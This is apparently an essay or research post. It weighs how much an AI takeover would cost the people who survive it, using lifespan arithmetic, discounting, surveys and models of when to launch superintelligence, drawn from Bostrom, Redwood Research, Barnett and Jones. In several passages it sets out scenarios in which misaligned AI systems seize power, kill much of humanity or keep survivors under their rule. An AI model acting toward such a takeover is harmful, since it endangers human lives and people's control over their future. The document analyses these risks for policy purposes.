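A long life that depends on the rulers' discretion is also less secure than it looks. If survivors always had the death rate of healthy twenty-year-olds, about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Adding a 0.5% chance each year that their rulers lose interest and let everyone die would reduce that to 1/(0.0007 + 0.005), or about 175 years. Aligned AI could fail people too, but people would have some power to correct it.

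### Trade instead of takeover

Matthew Barnett doubts that misaligned AI systems would need to seize power. He thinks any single system is unlikely to become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Instead, he expects AI systems with their own goals to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and earn property, much as genetically engineered people might if they were cleverer than everyone else. These AI systems would gain by trading with us, and we could gain too.

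Redwood Research's definition of takeover excludes power that AI systems acquire through deals they largely honour, so the possibility of such deals doesn't make takeovers any gentler. It does change what people could have without a takeover. If misaligned systems sold medicine that let people live for centuries, they wouldn't need aligned AI for that, and a takeover could deprive them of benefits they would have got even if alignment had failed.

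The weak point in Barnett's hope is that people may have little to sell once machines can do every job, so those without land or other property could go without the medicine. The AI systems would also have to keep respecting human property after they became strong enough to take it. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with us once it could turn our atoms into a better trading partner. Barnett's hope is therefore strongest if many AI systems of similar strength depend on the same laws, because a system that robbed humans would then threaten the property of the others.

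### How much of the loss remains

Let k be the chance that someone who survives a takeover gets the full 1,400 years in good conditions, and suppose that survivors otherwise live out an ordinary 40. On average, each survivor then has 40 + 1,360k years. If aligned AI would have given everyone 1,400 years, the loss per person, averaged over the living and the dead, is

1,400 − (1 − d) × (40 + 1,360k)

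When half of humanity dies, this simplifies to 1,380 − 680k. The table also shows the loss if nobody dies and if 89% do.

| Chance that a survivor gets a long, good life (k) | Nobody dies | Half die | 89% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,360 years | 1,380 years | 1,396 years |
| 0.5 | 680 years | 1,040 years | 1,321 years |
| 1 | 0 | 700 years | 1,246 years |

If k is 1, the survivors lose no years at all, and the dead bear the whole of the remaining loss. In a bloodless takeover, nothing then remains of the loss except whatever people lose by having no say in their future. (Longtermists would still call this a disaster, because of everything beyond the survivors' lives that humanity would no longer control.)

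Redwood Research argues that whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people matters little for practical decisions. On a person-affecting view, that depends on k, because the death toll matters more the better survivors would fare under AI rule. If survivors live only ordinary lives, the average loss is 1,370 years per person when 25% die and 1,396 when 90% do, a small difference. But if all survivors get 1,400 years, the average loss is 350 years in the first case and 1,260 in the second.

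The value of k should be the fraction of survivors who live through a kind takeover. Kind takeovers probably leave more survivors, so k is likely to be higher than the fraction of takeovers that are kind. Suppose that half of all takeovers kill 90% of people and leave the rest with ordinary lives, while the other half kill 10% and give the rest 1,400 years. Half of the takeovers are kind, but 90% of survivors live through a kind one, so k is 0.9. The average loss is then 768 years, whereas setting k to 0.5 would give 1,040.

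Redwood Research's figures allow a rough guess at k. They include a 30% chance that AI systems would care enough about human survival to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on it. If fighting still killed a quarter of people in those cases, the cases would account for 22.5 of the 50 percentage points of humanity expected to survive, or 45% of expected survivors. If all of those survivors got long, good lives and nobody else did, k would be 0.45 and the loss 1,074 years. This estimate of k could easily be too high, because AI systems might want humans to exist without wanting each of them to flourish. It could also be too low, because AI systems that cared less about humans might still provide medicine.

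The quality of those long lives matters as much as their number. If every survivor got 1,400 years, but captivity made each year worth half as much as a year with aligned AI, each survivor would lose the equivalent of 700 good years. The average loss would be almost the same if half of the survivors got 1,400 good years and the other half got an ordinary 40.

All these figures assume that aligned AI would certainly have given everyone 1,400 years. In the more cautious example, people had only a 10% chance of benefiting. Developing a treatment would be no easier after a takeover. If there is again a 25% chance of a treatment within 25 years, and 80% of the takeover's survivors live that long, k is at most 20%. If the AI gives the treatment to 45% of those still alive, k falls to 9%, and the takeover's survivors would have about 162 years left on average, compared with 176 under aligned AI.

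On those numbers, each survivor loses only about 14 years. The loss is small because, in the example, human owners withhold the treatment from half of the people who could use it, and the AI ruler is only slightly less generous. If the AI gave the treatment to more than half of those who lived to need it, survivors would on average live longer under its rule than under aligned AI. If it gave the treatment to nobody, they would lose 136 years each.

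## How much centuries of extra life are worth to a person

The totals so far give equal weight to every year of life that survivors of a takeover would miss, whether it falls in this century or in the year 3300. This makes another 1,400 years of life worth exactly 35 times as much as another 40. If R stands for this ratio, then in the worked example, where half of humanity dies and the survivors live ordinary lives, the full loss is 2R − 1 times the direct death toll, or 69 times when R is 35. There are several reasons to think that R should be lower.

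### Discounting one's own future

People often prefer to have good things early in case they die before later ones arrive. The death rates in Bostrom's model already account for this risk, so a discount rate represents only pure time preference, which means caring less about something just because it is further away in time.

With a constant yearly death rate m and discount rate ρ, the value of a person's remaining life is 1/(m + ρ). Bostrom's death rates are 1/40, or 2.5%, without advanced AI and 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, with aligned AI. At a discount rate of 3%, the two lives are worth

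1/(0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2 discounted years

1/(0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6 discounted years

R therefore falls from 35 to 1.8, and the multiplier from 69 to about 2.6. The years after the first hundred add only about one and a half discounted years to the longer life. Even living forever would be worth 33.3 discounted years. Bostrom also tries rates of 1.5% and 5%, which give multipliers of 4.1 and 2.0.

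A constant death rate also implies that many people die soon and a few live much longer than 40 years. If Ruth were certain to die at 80, her ordinary 40 years would be worth 23.3 discounted years, and R would be only 1.4.

Discounting future years makes it matter more whether a takeover kills people. Without discounting, the loss from a takeover that kills nobody but leaves people with ordinary lives is 97% as large as the loss from one that kills everybody. At a 3% discount rate, it is 44% as large. Even then, on Bostrom's death rates, each survivor misses 14.4 discounted years, about four-fifths of what a person would lose by dying today in a world without advanced AI.

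The simplest argument for discounting later years is that people do it, and they are entitled to decide what matters in their own lives. If Ruth cares more about next year than about the year she turns 500, someone acting on her behalf should perhaps do the same. Houlden (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's work on AI risk, distinguishes this personal discount rate from the rate a government uses for future generations. Houlden puts the American and British governments' rate at roughly 2 to 4%. But a government's rate is not evidence of how much Ruth should care about her own later life. Official rates also often allow for people growing richer, which doesn't make a year of life worth less.

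People's actual impatience isn't a very good guide either. Bostrom describes someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain the hesitation, and nobody would plan their life using a rate that high.

Even a 3% annual discount rate implies that an hour of pain today matters as much as twenty hours of the same pain a century from now, or more than three million hours in five centuries. The later pain will be just as bad, and it will happen to the same person. If distance in time is the only difference, it seems a poor reason to care so much less about it.

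Uncertainty is a better reason for caution about the distant future. Wars could break out, treatments could stop working, or life could become much worse. But estimates of how long and how good life will be should include these dangers explicitly, rather than leave them hidden in a discount rate. To reduce the value of a long life as much as a 3% discount rate does, the dangers would have to amount to a 3% chance each year of losing everything, which would leave only about one person in twenty alive after a century.

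It is therefore hard to justify a 3% rate by pure time preference alone. But a much lower rate would still make a large difference. The multiplier is 5.5 at 1% a year and 29 at 0.1%.

### When each extra year adds less

Someone who doesn't discount might still think the thousandth year of a life adds less than the fiftieth. Bostrom compares adding ten years to a life of 30 years with adding ten to a life of 1,390. Most people would probably think the first addition more valuable. He also points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even though the toss wouldn't change their expected remaining years.

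To allow for this, Bostrom uses a standard formula in which the value of L years is proportional to

L^(1 − γ)

The number γ measures curvature, or how quickly extra years lose value. If γ is zero, every year is worth the same. Bostrom mainly uses 0.26, based on health economics studies with estimates from 0.15 to 0.35. At 0.26, R is 35^0.74, or about 14, and the multiplier is about 27. The multiplier is 40 if γ is 0.15 and 19 if γ is 0.35.

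This reduces the loss much less than a 3% discount rate does, but the formula may overvalue very long lives. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 would refuse Bostrom's coin toss, and would risk death only for at least a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years. But they would also accept a 93% chance of dying today for a 7% chance of living another 1,400 years, which very few people would do. The estimates presumably come from choices between lifespans of ordinary length, so we have little reason to trust them for lives of more than a thousand years.

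We can also estimate R from the gambles people would take. If the highest risk of immediate death that someone would accept for 1,400 years is p, then R is 1/(1 − p). If p is 50%, the long life is worth only two ordinary ones and the multiplier is 3. But people might refuse the gamble because they dread dying soon or have children to look after. Their refusal would then be weak evidence of how much they would value the extra centuries if they could have them safely.

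Bostrom applies the curvature after discounting. With a 3% rate and a curvature of 0.26, R is 1.5 and the multiplier is 2.1. Applying both may count some impatience twice, because people who prefer early years to late ones will also seem to get less value from each addition to a long life.

### Why extra years differ from extra money

In these models, extra money loses value much faster than extra years of life as a person gets more of each, which is why lower mortality has a large effect in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

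Jones starts with a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% risk of extinction. Jones says these risks are made up. The society should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the risk, and that point depends on the value of a year of life. For the average American, that value is about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption of about $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the benefit and the risk balance when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

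How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount, they should run it for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If each year brings a 2% risk instead of 1%, they should never start, because the risk would be worth taking only while a year of life was worth less than five times a year's consumption, and it is already worth six times.

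(The 2 in Jones's model is a curvature for consumption, and Bostrom's 0.26 is a curvature for years of life.)

With a curvature above 1, extra consumption can raise the value of a year of life only up to a limit. In Jones's example with a curvature of 2, the value of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. A year at today's average is worth 6, and a year of infinite consumption would be worth 7, only a sixth more.

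Jones then considers a choice between adopting AI immediately and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a constant 1% risk of dying each year, so their life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, they face a single risk of extinction at the start, and if they survive, they get faster growth and perhaps better medicine. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for each set of benefits.

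| What AI provides if people survive | Consumption curvature of 2 | Consumption curvature of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by a couple of percentage points at most, while halving the death rate raises it by more than twenty. In the Stanford article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones called this the surprise in the results and summarised it as a change from 4% to "25 percent or even more".

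The formula for discounted years explains the jump. Jones uses an effective discount rate of 1% and, without AI, a death rate of 1%, so a life of constant quality is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as 50 years for certain, so people could accept a 25% risk even if they became no richer.

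Better medicine adds new years of life, each with its own meals, friendships and work, while extra money only improves the years people already have. Extinction would deprive people of the added years.

Jones's planner also counts people not yet born, but this calculation gives the same results if it counts only people alive today and each of them discounts the future at 1%. With a consumption curvature of 2 and Bostrom's death rates instead of Jones's, the acceptable risk rises to about 72%.

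This doesn't prove that extra years keep their value. Jones's model adds up the value of each year separately, and apart from discounting, a year with a given income is worth the same at age 30 as at age 900. That is a reasonable assumption when life expectancy rises from 100 to 200. It is less obvious that the value of each year is independent of the others over 1,400 years.

### Boredom

The best-known argument against very long life comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who based it on a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, a singer, drank an elixir of life at 42 and has remained 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent to everything, and when the time comes to drink the elixir again, she refuses and dies.

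Williams thought that we want to go on living mainly because some of our desires give us something to live for, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. A desire for dinner is different, because most people want dinner only if they will be alive to eat it. He argued that over a long enough life, someone with a fixed character will either satisfy the desires that give them something to live for or lose interest in them, and then nothing new can happen that would matter to them. If their character changes instead, they may acquire new desires, but it is unclear why the original person should look forward to a life organised around interests they don't share.

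Some pleasures don't seem to wear out in this way. People can enjoy good food, music and the company of friends again and again, as long as enough time passes in between. Other activities don't consist of a finite list of tasks. A mathematician who solves a problem usually finds more problems, and a friend could change over two hundred years. Tsuruta also rejects Williams's conclusion in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* and argues that even an immortal life can be desirable.

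The change in character need not be as alarming as Williams feared either. Few people at 60 have the interests they had at 15, but most 15-year-olds would still want to live to 60. People can welcome new interests if they acquire them gradually and for reasons they would understand.

Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's view, that people with certain unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. The warning is plausible for an immortality that nobody could escape, but 1,400 years is not for ever. A person who grew tired of life under aligned AI could presumably stop taking the treatment, so trying two hundred years would not be much of a gamble.

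After a takeover, an AI that kept humans alive for its own purposes could go on extending the lives of people who wanted to die. Boredom is therefore a stronger objection to the long lives such an AI might provide than to the long lives people would have with aligned AI.

If Williams is right and everyone loses all reason to live after another three hundred years, the average person would get about 270 worthwhile years, since some people would die in accidents first. R would be just under 7, and the multiplier would be 12.5. Boredom would then remove four-fifths of the benefit, but people who expected to live another 40 years would still miss out on a great deal.

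### Weakening ties to one's later self

Ruth at 900 might remember almost nothing of being 40. She could have different friends, beliefs and ambitions, and speak a language that doesn't exist yet. Ruth at 40 might have little reason to care about this older Ruth, even if the older Ruth enjoyed her life very much.

McMahan's theory of how much reason people have to care about a future good supports this doubt. On his theory, that depends on how large the good is and on how strongly their present mind is connected to the mind that will enjoy it. Memories, intentions, beliefs and character all help to connect them. McMahan used this to explain why dying seems less bad for a newborn than for a twenty-year-old. The newborn loses more years but has only weak psychological ties to the adult it would have become.

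We may be like that baby in relation to our nine-hundred-year-old selves. If so, we have a reason other than impatience to discount the distant future. If the ties between a person's present and future selves weaken by half every hundred years, the effect in the formula is the same as a discount rate of about 0.7% a year, which makes R 4.2 and the multiplier 7.4. If the ties halve every fifty years, the multiplier falls to 4.3.

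One reply is that each stage of a long life would have strong ties to the stages near it. Ruth at 40 cares about Ruth at 60, who will care about Ruth at 80, and so on for centuries. But caring about someone doesn't always mean caring equally about everyone they care about. I may love my sister but not care much about her colleagues' children.

The rate at which a person's ties to their future self weaken isn't fixed. People who live very long lives might keep diaries, old friends and lifelong projects, and medicine that could reverse ageing might also improve memory. Someone might be at least as connected to themselves at 300 as adults now are to themselves as small children, and many of us are glad that our lives weren't cut short in childhood.

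Each year of Ruth's life will be worth living to her when it arrives, so from the point of view of her whole life all those years count equally, which supports the original figure of 35. McMahan's theory supports a lower figure because it values the years by how much they matter to Ruth now.

The lower one is a particular problem for the argument about lost benefits, because that argument counts only people who already exist. If Ruth at 900 has hardly any connection to Ruth today, she is rather like a new person who may never exist, and on a narrow person-affecting view such a person's happiness does not count. People who care about the living but not about future generations therefore need a reason to treat the distant stages of a living person's life differently from the lives of possible descendants. Both stages belong to Ruth, but that is such a reason only if identity matters even when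 the psychological ties are almost gone.

### The full cup

On a simpler view, about seventy years make a full life, and living much longer is not significantly better. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, because there is no point in pouring more into a full cup. He distinguishes it from the idea in medical ethics that everyone deserves a fair share of years. If people normally lived to 500, a fair share would presumably be about 500 years, but on the full cup view about seventy years would still make a full life.

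Bostrom rejects the view because it confuses age with the misfortunes that now come with it. Many old people are ill, lonely or in pain, and have little to look forward to, so more years in that condition may understandably seem unattractive. But someone who is healthy at seventy, with healthy friends and a rapidly improving world to live in, has much the same reasons to go on living as anyone else.

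Even under present conditions, very old people often value their remaining time highly. Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated this reluctance. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to give up time.

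*Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* offers a different reason to stop. It argues that a limit of about a hundred years could give a person's acts of love a particular meaning, since they would be choosing how to spend a fixed and fairly short life. It admits that a limit of 200 or 300 years could serve the same purpose, but mentions crowded job markets and the accumulated tiredness of a life of hard work as reasons to prefer 100. Aligned AI might weaken both reasons, because people might no longer need jobs and rejuvenation might relieve at least the physical tiredness.

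The strict version of the full cup view would remove nearly all the value of extra years. The average person alive today is in their thirties and already expects to live past seventy. If the years after that counted for nothing, R would be about 1, and so would the multiplier, unless aligned AI made ordinary years better. In a milder version, each year after the usual 40 is worth a tenth of an earlier one. The long life is then worth 176 ordinary years, which gives a multiplier of 7.8.

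### What people say they want

Surveys differ widely on how many people want long lives. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* reports a 2013 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,012 American adults. Asked whether they would personally want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live decades longer, to at least 120, 38% said yes and 56% said no. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, and 9% wanted to live past 100.

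The question was deliberately vague about how healthy people would be at 120, and many of those who said no may have pictured decades in a nursing home. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* by asking 1,000 people whether they wanted to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When offered only mental or only physical youthfulness, about 65% chose 85. When offered both, about 80% chose 120 or more, and 42% of all respondents chose to live indefinitely.

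Donner and colleagues repeated the survey with 1,500 other people. This time, 74% wanted to live to at least 120 if they were guaranteed good health, compared with 57% if they weren't. The guarantee made much less difference than it had in the first survey.

A more recent survey casts doubt on whether good health explains the difference at all. In *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed home interviews conducted in 2024 with 2,003 adults in Singapore. Interviewers asked how long they would want to live if they could keep their "optimal physical and mental health forever". About 65% chose between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8% wanted more than 120.

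Culture may be part of the reason. Rosenthal and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which Americans and Germans tended to want longer lives than people in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The answer choices could matter too, because people who have never thought seriously about living for centuries may pick something near the middle. Three of the four choices in the American survey were 120 or more, and 100 was not an option. In the Singapore survey, three of the five choices were 120 or less.

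People's answers may also reflect how they think the treatments would affect society. In Pew Research Center's 2013 American survey, two-thirds expected only the wealthy would get the treatments, and 58% thought them fundamentally unnatural. Among those who thought the treatments would be bad for society, 83% didn't want them personally. A person can refuse a treatment out of concern for others and still believe it would benefit whoever took it.

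*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey in which 198 British participants chose between small populations with long lives and larger populations with shorter ones. For example, 69% preferred two million people living to 100 over 64 million living to 75. The preference for longer lives began to disappear once lifespans reached about 150 years, and only 52% preferred the small population when its members lived to 200. This suggests that people see less value in years beyond 150, at least for others, but the sample was small.

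These surveys are better evidence about how many people would currently accept treatment than about the value of a long life. Suppose each year keeps its full value, everyone can have the treatment, and only the people who say they want a very long life would take it. The multiplier would be about 30 if these were the 42% of Americans who wanted to live indefinitely, and about 6 if they were the 8% in Singapore who wanted to live past 120.

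Such answers could easily change once the treatment existed. A 40-year-old who says they want to live to 90 isn't facing death, but at 89 they might be healthy and still have plans. Aligned AI would let them decide each year whether to keep living, so they could benefit from the choice even if they don't now want all 1,400 years.

### The multiplier under each assumption

The table assumes that half of humanity dies in the takeover, that the survivors live ordinary lives, and that, except where noted, a year with aligned AI is as good as a year now. The third column assumes that everyone would have received the full 1,400 years under aligned AI. The last column assumes that each person had only a 10% chance of receiving them, as in the more cautious example earlier, but with no wait for the treatment. At a discount rate of 3%, a 25-year wait would cut the value of the extra years by more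 than half.

| How people value extra years | Value of 1,400 years compared with 40 (R) | Multiple of the direct death toll | Multiple with a 10% chance of benefiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 35 | 69 | 7.8 |
| Discount rate of 1.5% | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Discount rate of 3% | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Discount rate of 5% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Discount rate of 3%; years with aligned AI are twice as good | 3.6 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
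| Curvature of 0.15 | 21 | 40 | 4.9 |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 14 | 27 | 3.6 |
| Curvature of 0.35 | 10 | 19 | 2.8 |
| Discount rate of 3% and curvature of 0.26 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Life loses its value after 300 more years | 6.8 | 12.5 | 2.2 |
| Ties to one's later self halve every century | 4.2 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Years after the first 40 are worth a tenth as much | 4.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Years after the first 40 are worth nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

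## Why the same reasoning counts against delay

Suppose the laboratory is still standing, but the government orders it to spend another ten years checking that the drug is safe. Ruth, who is 40, will very probably live to take it, while her aunt, who is 80, will more likely than not die first. If she does, she loses about as much from the delay as Ruth lost from the fire, even though the government meant well.

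Anyone who thinks that an AI takeover harms its survivors by denying them centuries of life has to accept that people who die while waiting for a safer system lose those centuries too. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing starts from this point. He thinks building superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison other writers had used. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, and the best decision depends on how dangerous the operation is and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

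### Now or never

If the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, the earlier comparison of 40 years with 1,400 favours launching as long as the risk that everyone dies is below about 97%. Bostrom raises the limit to 98.6% if a year after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now, and to 99.7% if ten times as good. Even if people gained only 20 years, doubling the quality of life would raise the limit to about 67%.

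These limits apply when a misaligned system would kill everyone. The tolerable chance of misalignment is higher if the system might spare some people, and how much higher depends on what the survivors would get. One can apply his models to a takeover that leaves survivors by multiplying the chance of the takeover by the share of the long life that the average person would lose in it. In the worked example, where half of humanity dies and everyone else lives an ordinary 40 years, the average person loses 1,380 years out of 1,400, or nearly 99%. A 20% chance of such a takeover is almost as bad as a 20% chance that everyone dies. If all the survivors got 1,400 years, it would be as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies.

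Someone who counted only deaths would use 10% in both cases. So the lost benefits give people a reason to want aligned AI sooner, but also more reason to wait until it is safe.

### How long to wait

Bostrom next models how long developers should delay the launch while researchers make the technology safer. Before the launch, people die at a constant yearly rate m0 of 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, the rate falls to m1, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p0. Safety research lowers that risk by a fixed proportion g each year, so after a delay of t years the remaining risk is p0 × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g) is the equivalent continuous rate. If g is 10%, r is about 0.105.

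The number of years that someone alive today can expect to live is then

(1 − e^(−m0 × t))/m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt))/m1

The part before the plus sign is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Waiting makes the person less likely to be alive for the launch but makes the launch more likely to go well. The total is largest when the delay is

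t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year. If it starts at 20%, the expression in brackets is 1.07 and the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the expression is 2.68 and the best delay is a little over nine years. If it starts at 5%, the best choice is to launch immediately.

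The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should finally accept. They should launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), which in this example is 18.6%, a startlingly high risk to take with everyone's life. Faster progress makes it worth waiting for a lower risk, and at 50% a year the threshold drops to 3.4%. If progress is only 1% a year, the threshold rises to 69%, because another year of waiting reduces the risk so little.

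Very fast and very slow progress therefore both favour an early launch. If it's fast, researchers soon finish the job, and if it's slow, most people would die before it made much difference. Long delays are best only when the risk starts very high and progress is slow but still useful. At 1% a year, for example, the best delay is 14 years from a starting risk of 80%. (Bostrom's table also gives 14 years from a starting risk of 95%, but this must be a slip, because his formula gives 31.)

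The next table shows what happens when Bostrom adds a discount rate, a better life after the launch, and diminishing returns to extra years. The risk falls by 10% a year throughout.

| Model | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount rate of 3% | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
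| Discount rate of 3%; life twice as good after launch | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with a curvature of 0.26 | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The additions partly cancel each other out. In the last row, people who wait still launch at a risk of 18 to 21%, about the same as in the simplest model.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

The break-even rate is the yearly fall in risk at which one more year of delay gains exactly as much as it costs. In Bostrom's simplest model, it is

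m0 × (1 − p) − m1

where p is the current risk. During the year, a proportion m0 of people die, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. The small correction m1 reflects the extra ordinary year that everybody else gets before the launch. At a risk of 20%, the break-even rate is 1.9 percentage points a year. At 50% it is only 1.2, because the people who die while waiting would have had a worse chance anyway.

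But 2.5% is much too high a death rate for the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Bostrom gets 2.5% by converting an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant yearly risk, but under a constant risk people die much earlier than they do from ageing. In his model, 22% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, compared with fewer than 8% at today's death rate.

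At a death rate of 0.76% and a risk of 20%, this lowers the break-even rate from 1.9 points a year to about 0.5. It also makes the best delays much longer. Today's population will die somewhat faster as it ages, so we can suppose that 0.9% of people die each year during the wait. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to nearly ten years at a starting risk of 20%, and from nine years to about 18 at a starting risk of 50%.

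Discounting further weakens the case for speed. With a 3% discount rate, a death rate of 0.76% and a risk of 20%, the break-even rate is about zero if life after the launch is no better than life now. People would therefore be willing to delay the launch by a year even if doing so brought no extra safety.

The chance that aligned AI would cure ageing has a limited effect on the break-even rate. If people have only a 10% chance of benefiting, they lose about a tenth as much from a year's delay as they would if the benefit were certain. They also lose a tenth as much from a bloodless takeover that leaves them with ordinary lives, so the break-even rate stays about the same. If the takeover would kill everyone, they would lose their ordinary years as well, and the break-even rate at a risk of 20% falls from 0.5 points to about 0.3.

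Ryan Greenblatt, who made Redwood Research's estimate of deaths, has suggested rough break-even rates for different moral views. For someone who counts only existing people, he suggests about 1 percentage point a year. This assumes strongly diminishing returns to living standards above those of Americans today and to years of life beyond about 500. For longtermists, he suggests 0.01 to 0.1 points. The longtermist rate is above zero because waiting has its own dangers, such as a nuclear war after which people build AI less carefully.

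A longtermist who stops waiting once the risk is falling by only 0.1 percentage points a year may still accept a total risk much larger than 0.1%. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, for example, it will be about 1% at that point.

Greenblatt also guesses, with low confidence, that most people's actual preferences would give a rate closer to the longtermist one, perhaps three times as high. Most people don't seem to care much about life extension, but they care a lot about avoiding the ruin of their society.

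A critic of the 1-point rule argued that a society which always accepted a 1% chance of extinction to get AI a year sooner would probably be extinct within a century. That would be true if it faced a new gamble every year, since the risk would compound to 63% over 100 years. But the rule is about when to take a single gamble, and nobody has to make the same choice again once a launch has succeeded.

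Barnett gives two examples but no general rate for trading delay against risk. He thinks it would clearly be worthwhile to delay AI by one year if this reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not to delay it by ten years for a single point. The arithmetic supports both judgments. A ten-point reduction saves 820 million lives in expectation, far more than the 62 million people who die in a year. A one-point reduction saves 82 million, far fewer than the 620 million who would die in ten years at today's rate. (Barnett puts that number at nearly a billion.) But the examples involve reductions of 10 points and 0.1 points per year of delay, so they leave open almost the whole range that people disagree about.

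Barnett's case for speeding AI up rests mainly on empirical claims. He thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, and that delay would hardly reduce the chance. People made aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia safer by using them widely and fixing what went wrong, and he expects them to make AI safer in the same way. If he is right, delay would reduce the risk too little to meet even a low break-even rate. However, the comparison is weak for AI takeover, because engineers can study a plane crash and improve the next plane, but people might never get another attempt after a successful takeover.

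Barnett also points out that any AI powerful enough to kill everyone would be powerful enough to transform medicine. This is a good reply to people who take the dangers of superintelligence seriously but dismiss its benefits. The two abilities aren't quite equivalent, though, because making a deadly virus probably requires much less understanding of biology than making an old person young.

### Old and young

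An average break-even rate hides large differences between people. In rich countries, the yearly risk of death is about 5% for an eighty-year-old and about 0.16% for a forty-year-old. If launching AI carries a 20% risk, Ruth's aunt should accept a year's delay for her own sake only if it lowers that risk by at least 3.9 percentage points. For Ruth, the threshold is 0.05 points.

That puts Ruth within Greenblatt's range for longtermists, even if she cares only about herself. She would become less patient as she got older. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, she would want to wait 14 or 15 years, when it would be about 4%.

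| Whose decision | Break-even rate (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Everyone alive today, in Bostrom's simplest model (risk of 20%) | 1.9 |
| Everyone alive today, at the current death rate (risk of 20%) | 0.5 |
| An eighty-year-old in a rich country (risk of 20%) | 3.9 |
| A forty-year-old in a rich country (risk of 20%) | 0.05 |
| Existing people with diminishing returns (Greenblatt) | about 1 |
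| Longtermists (Greenblatt) | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Barnett | between 0.1 and 10 |

Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. If a government gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as prioritarians recommend, the best launch date is therefore earlier. Bostrom thinks that, on average, people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, because their lives are shorter.

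This argument is stronger for the sick and the old than for the poor. A farmer in Malawi would gain from an earlier launch only if the benefits reached her. If rich countries kept the treatments for themselves for thirty years, she would share the risk of the launch and might die before benefiting.

The difference between old and young also creates a political problem. People who are neither very old nor very ill would probably choose the launch date, and they would personally gain from waiting longer. By the time they were old, others who also preferred to wait might have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it if a single company or an international body controls the timing.

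### A pause after the system exists

Bostrom thinks a delay would achieve much more after someone is able to build a superintelligence than before. Until the system exists, safety researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which of their methods will still work on it. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects rapid progress at first, then a slowdown once they have solved the easier problems.

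In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year during the five years developers take to build the system. Once the system is ready, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for just under four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for another five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk is 20% today, it will be about 15% when the system is ready. With the same discount rate, quality of life and curvature as in the last row of the first table, the best plan is then to pause for nine months and launch at a risk of about 9%. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause is about 16 months.

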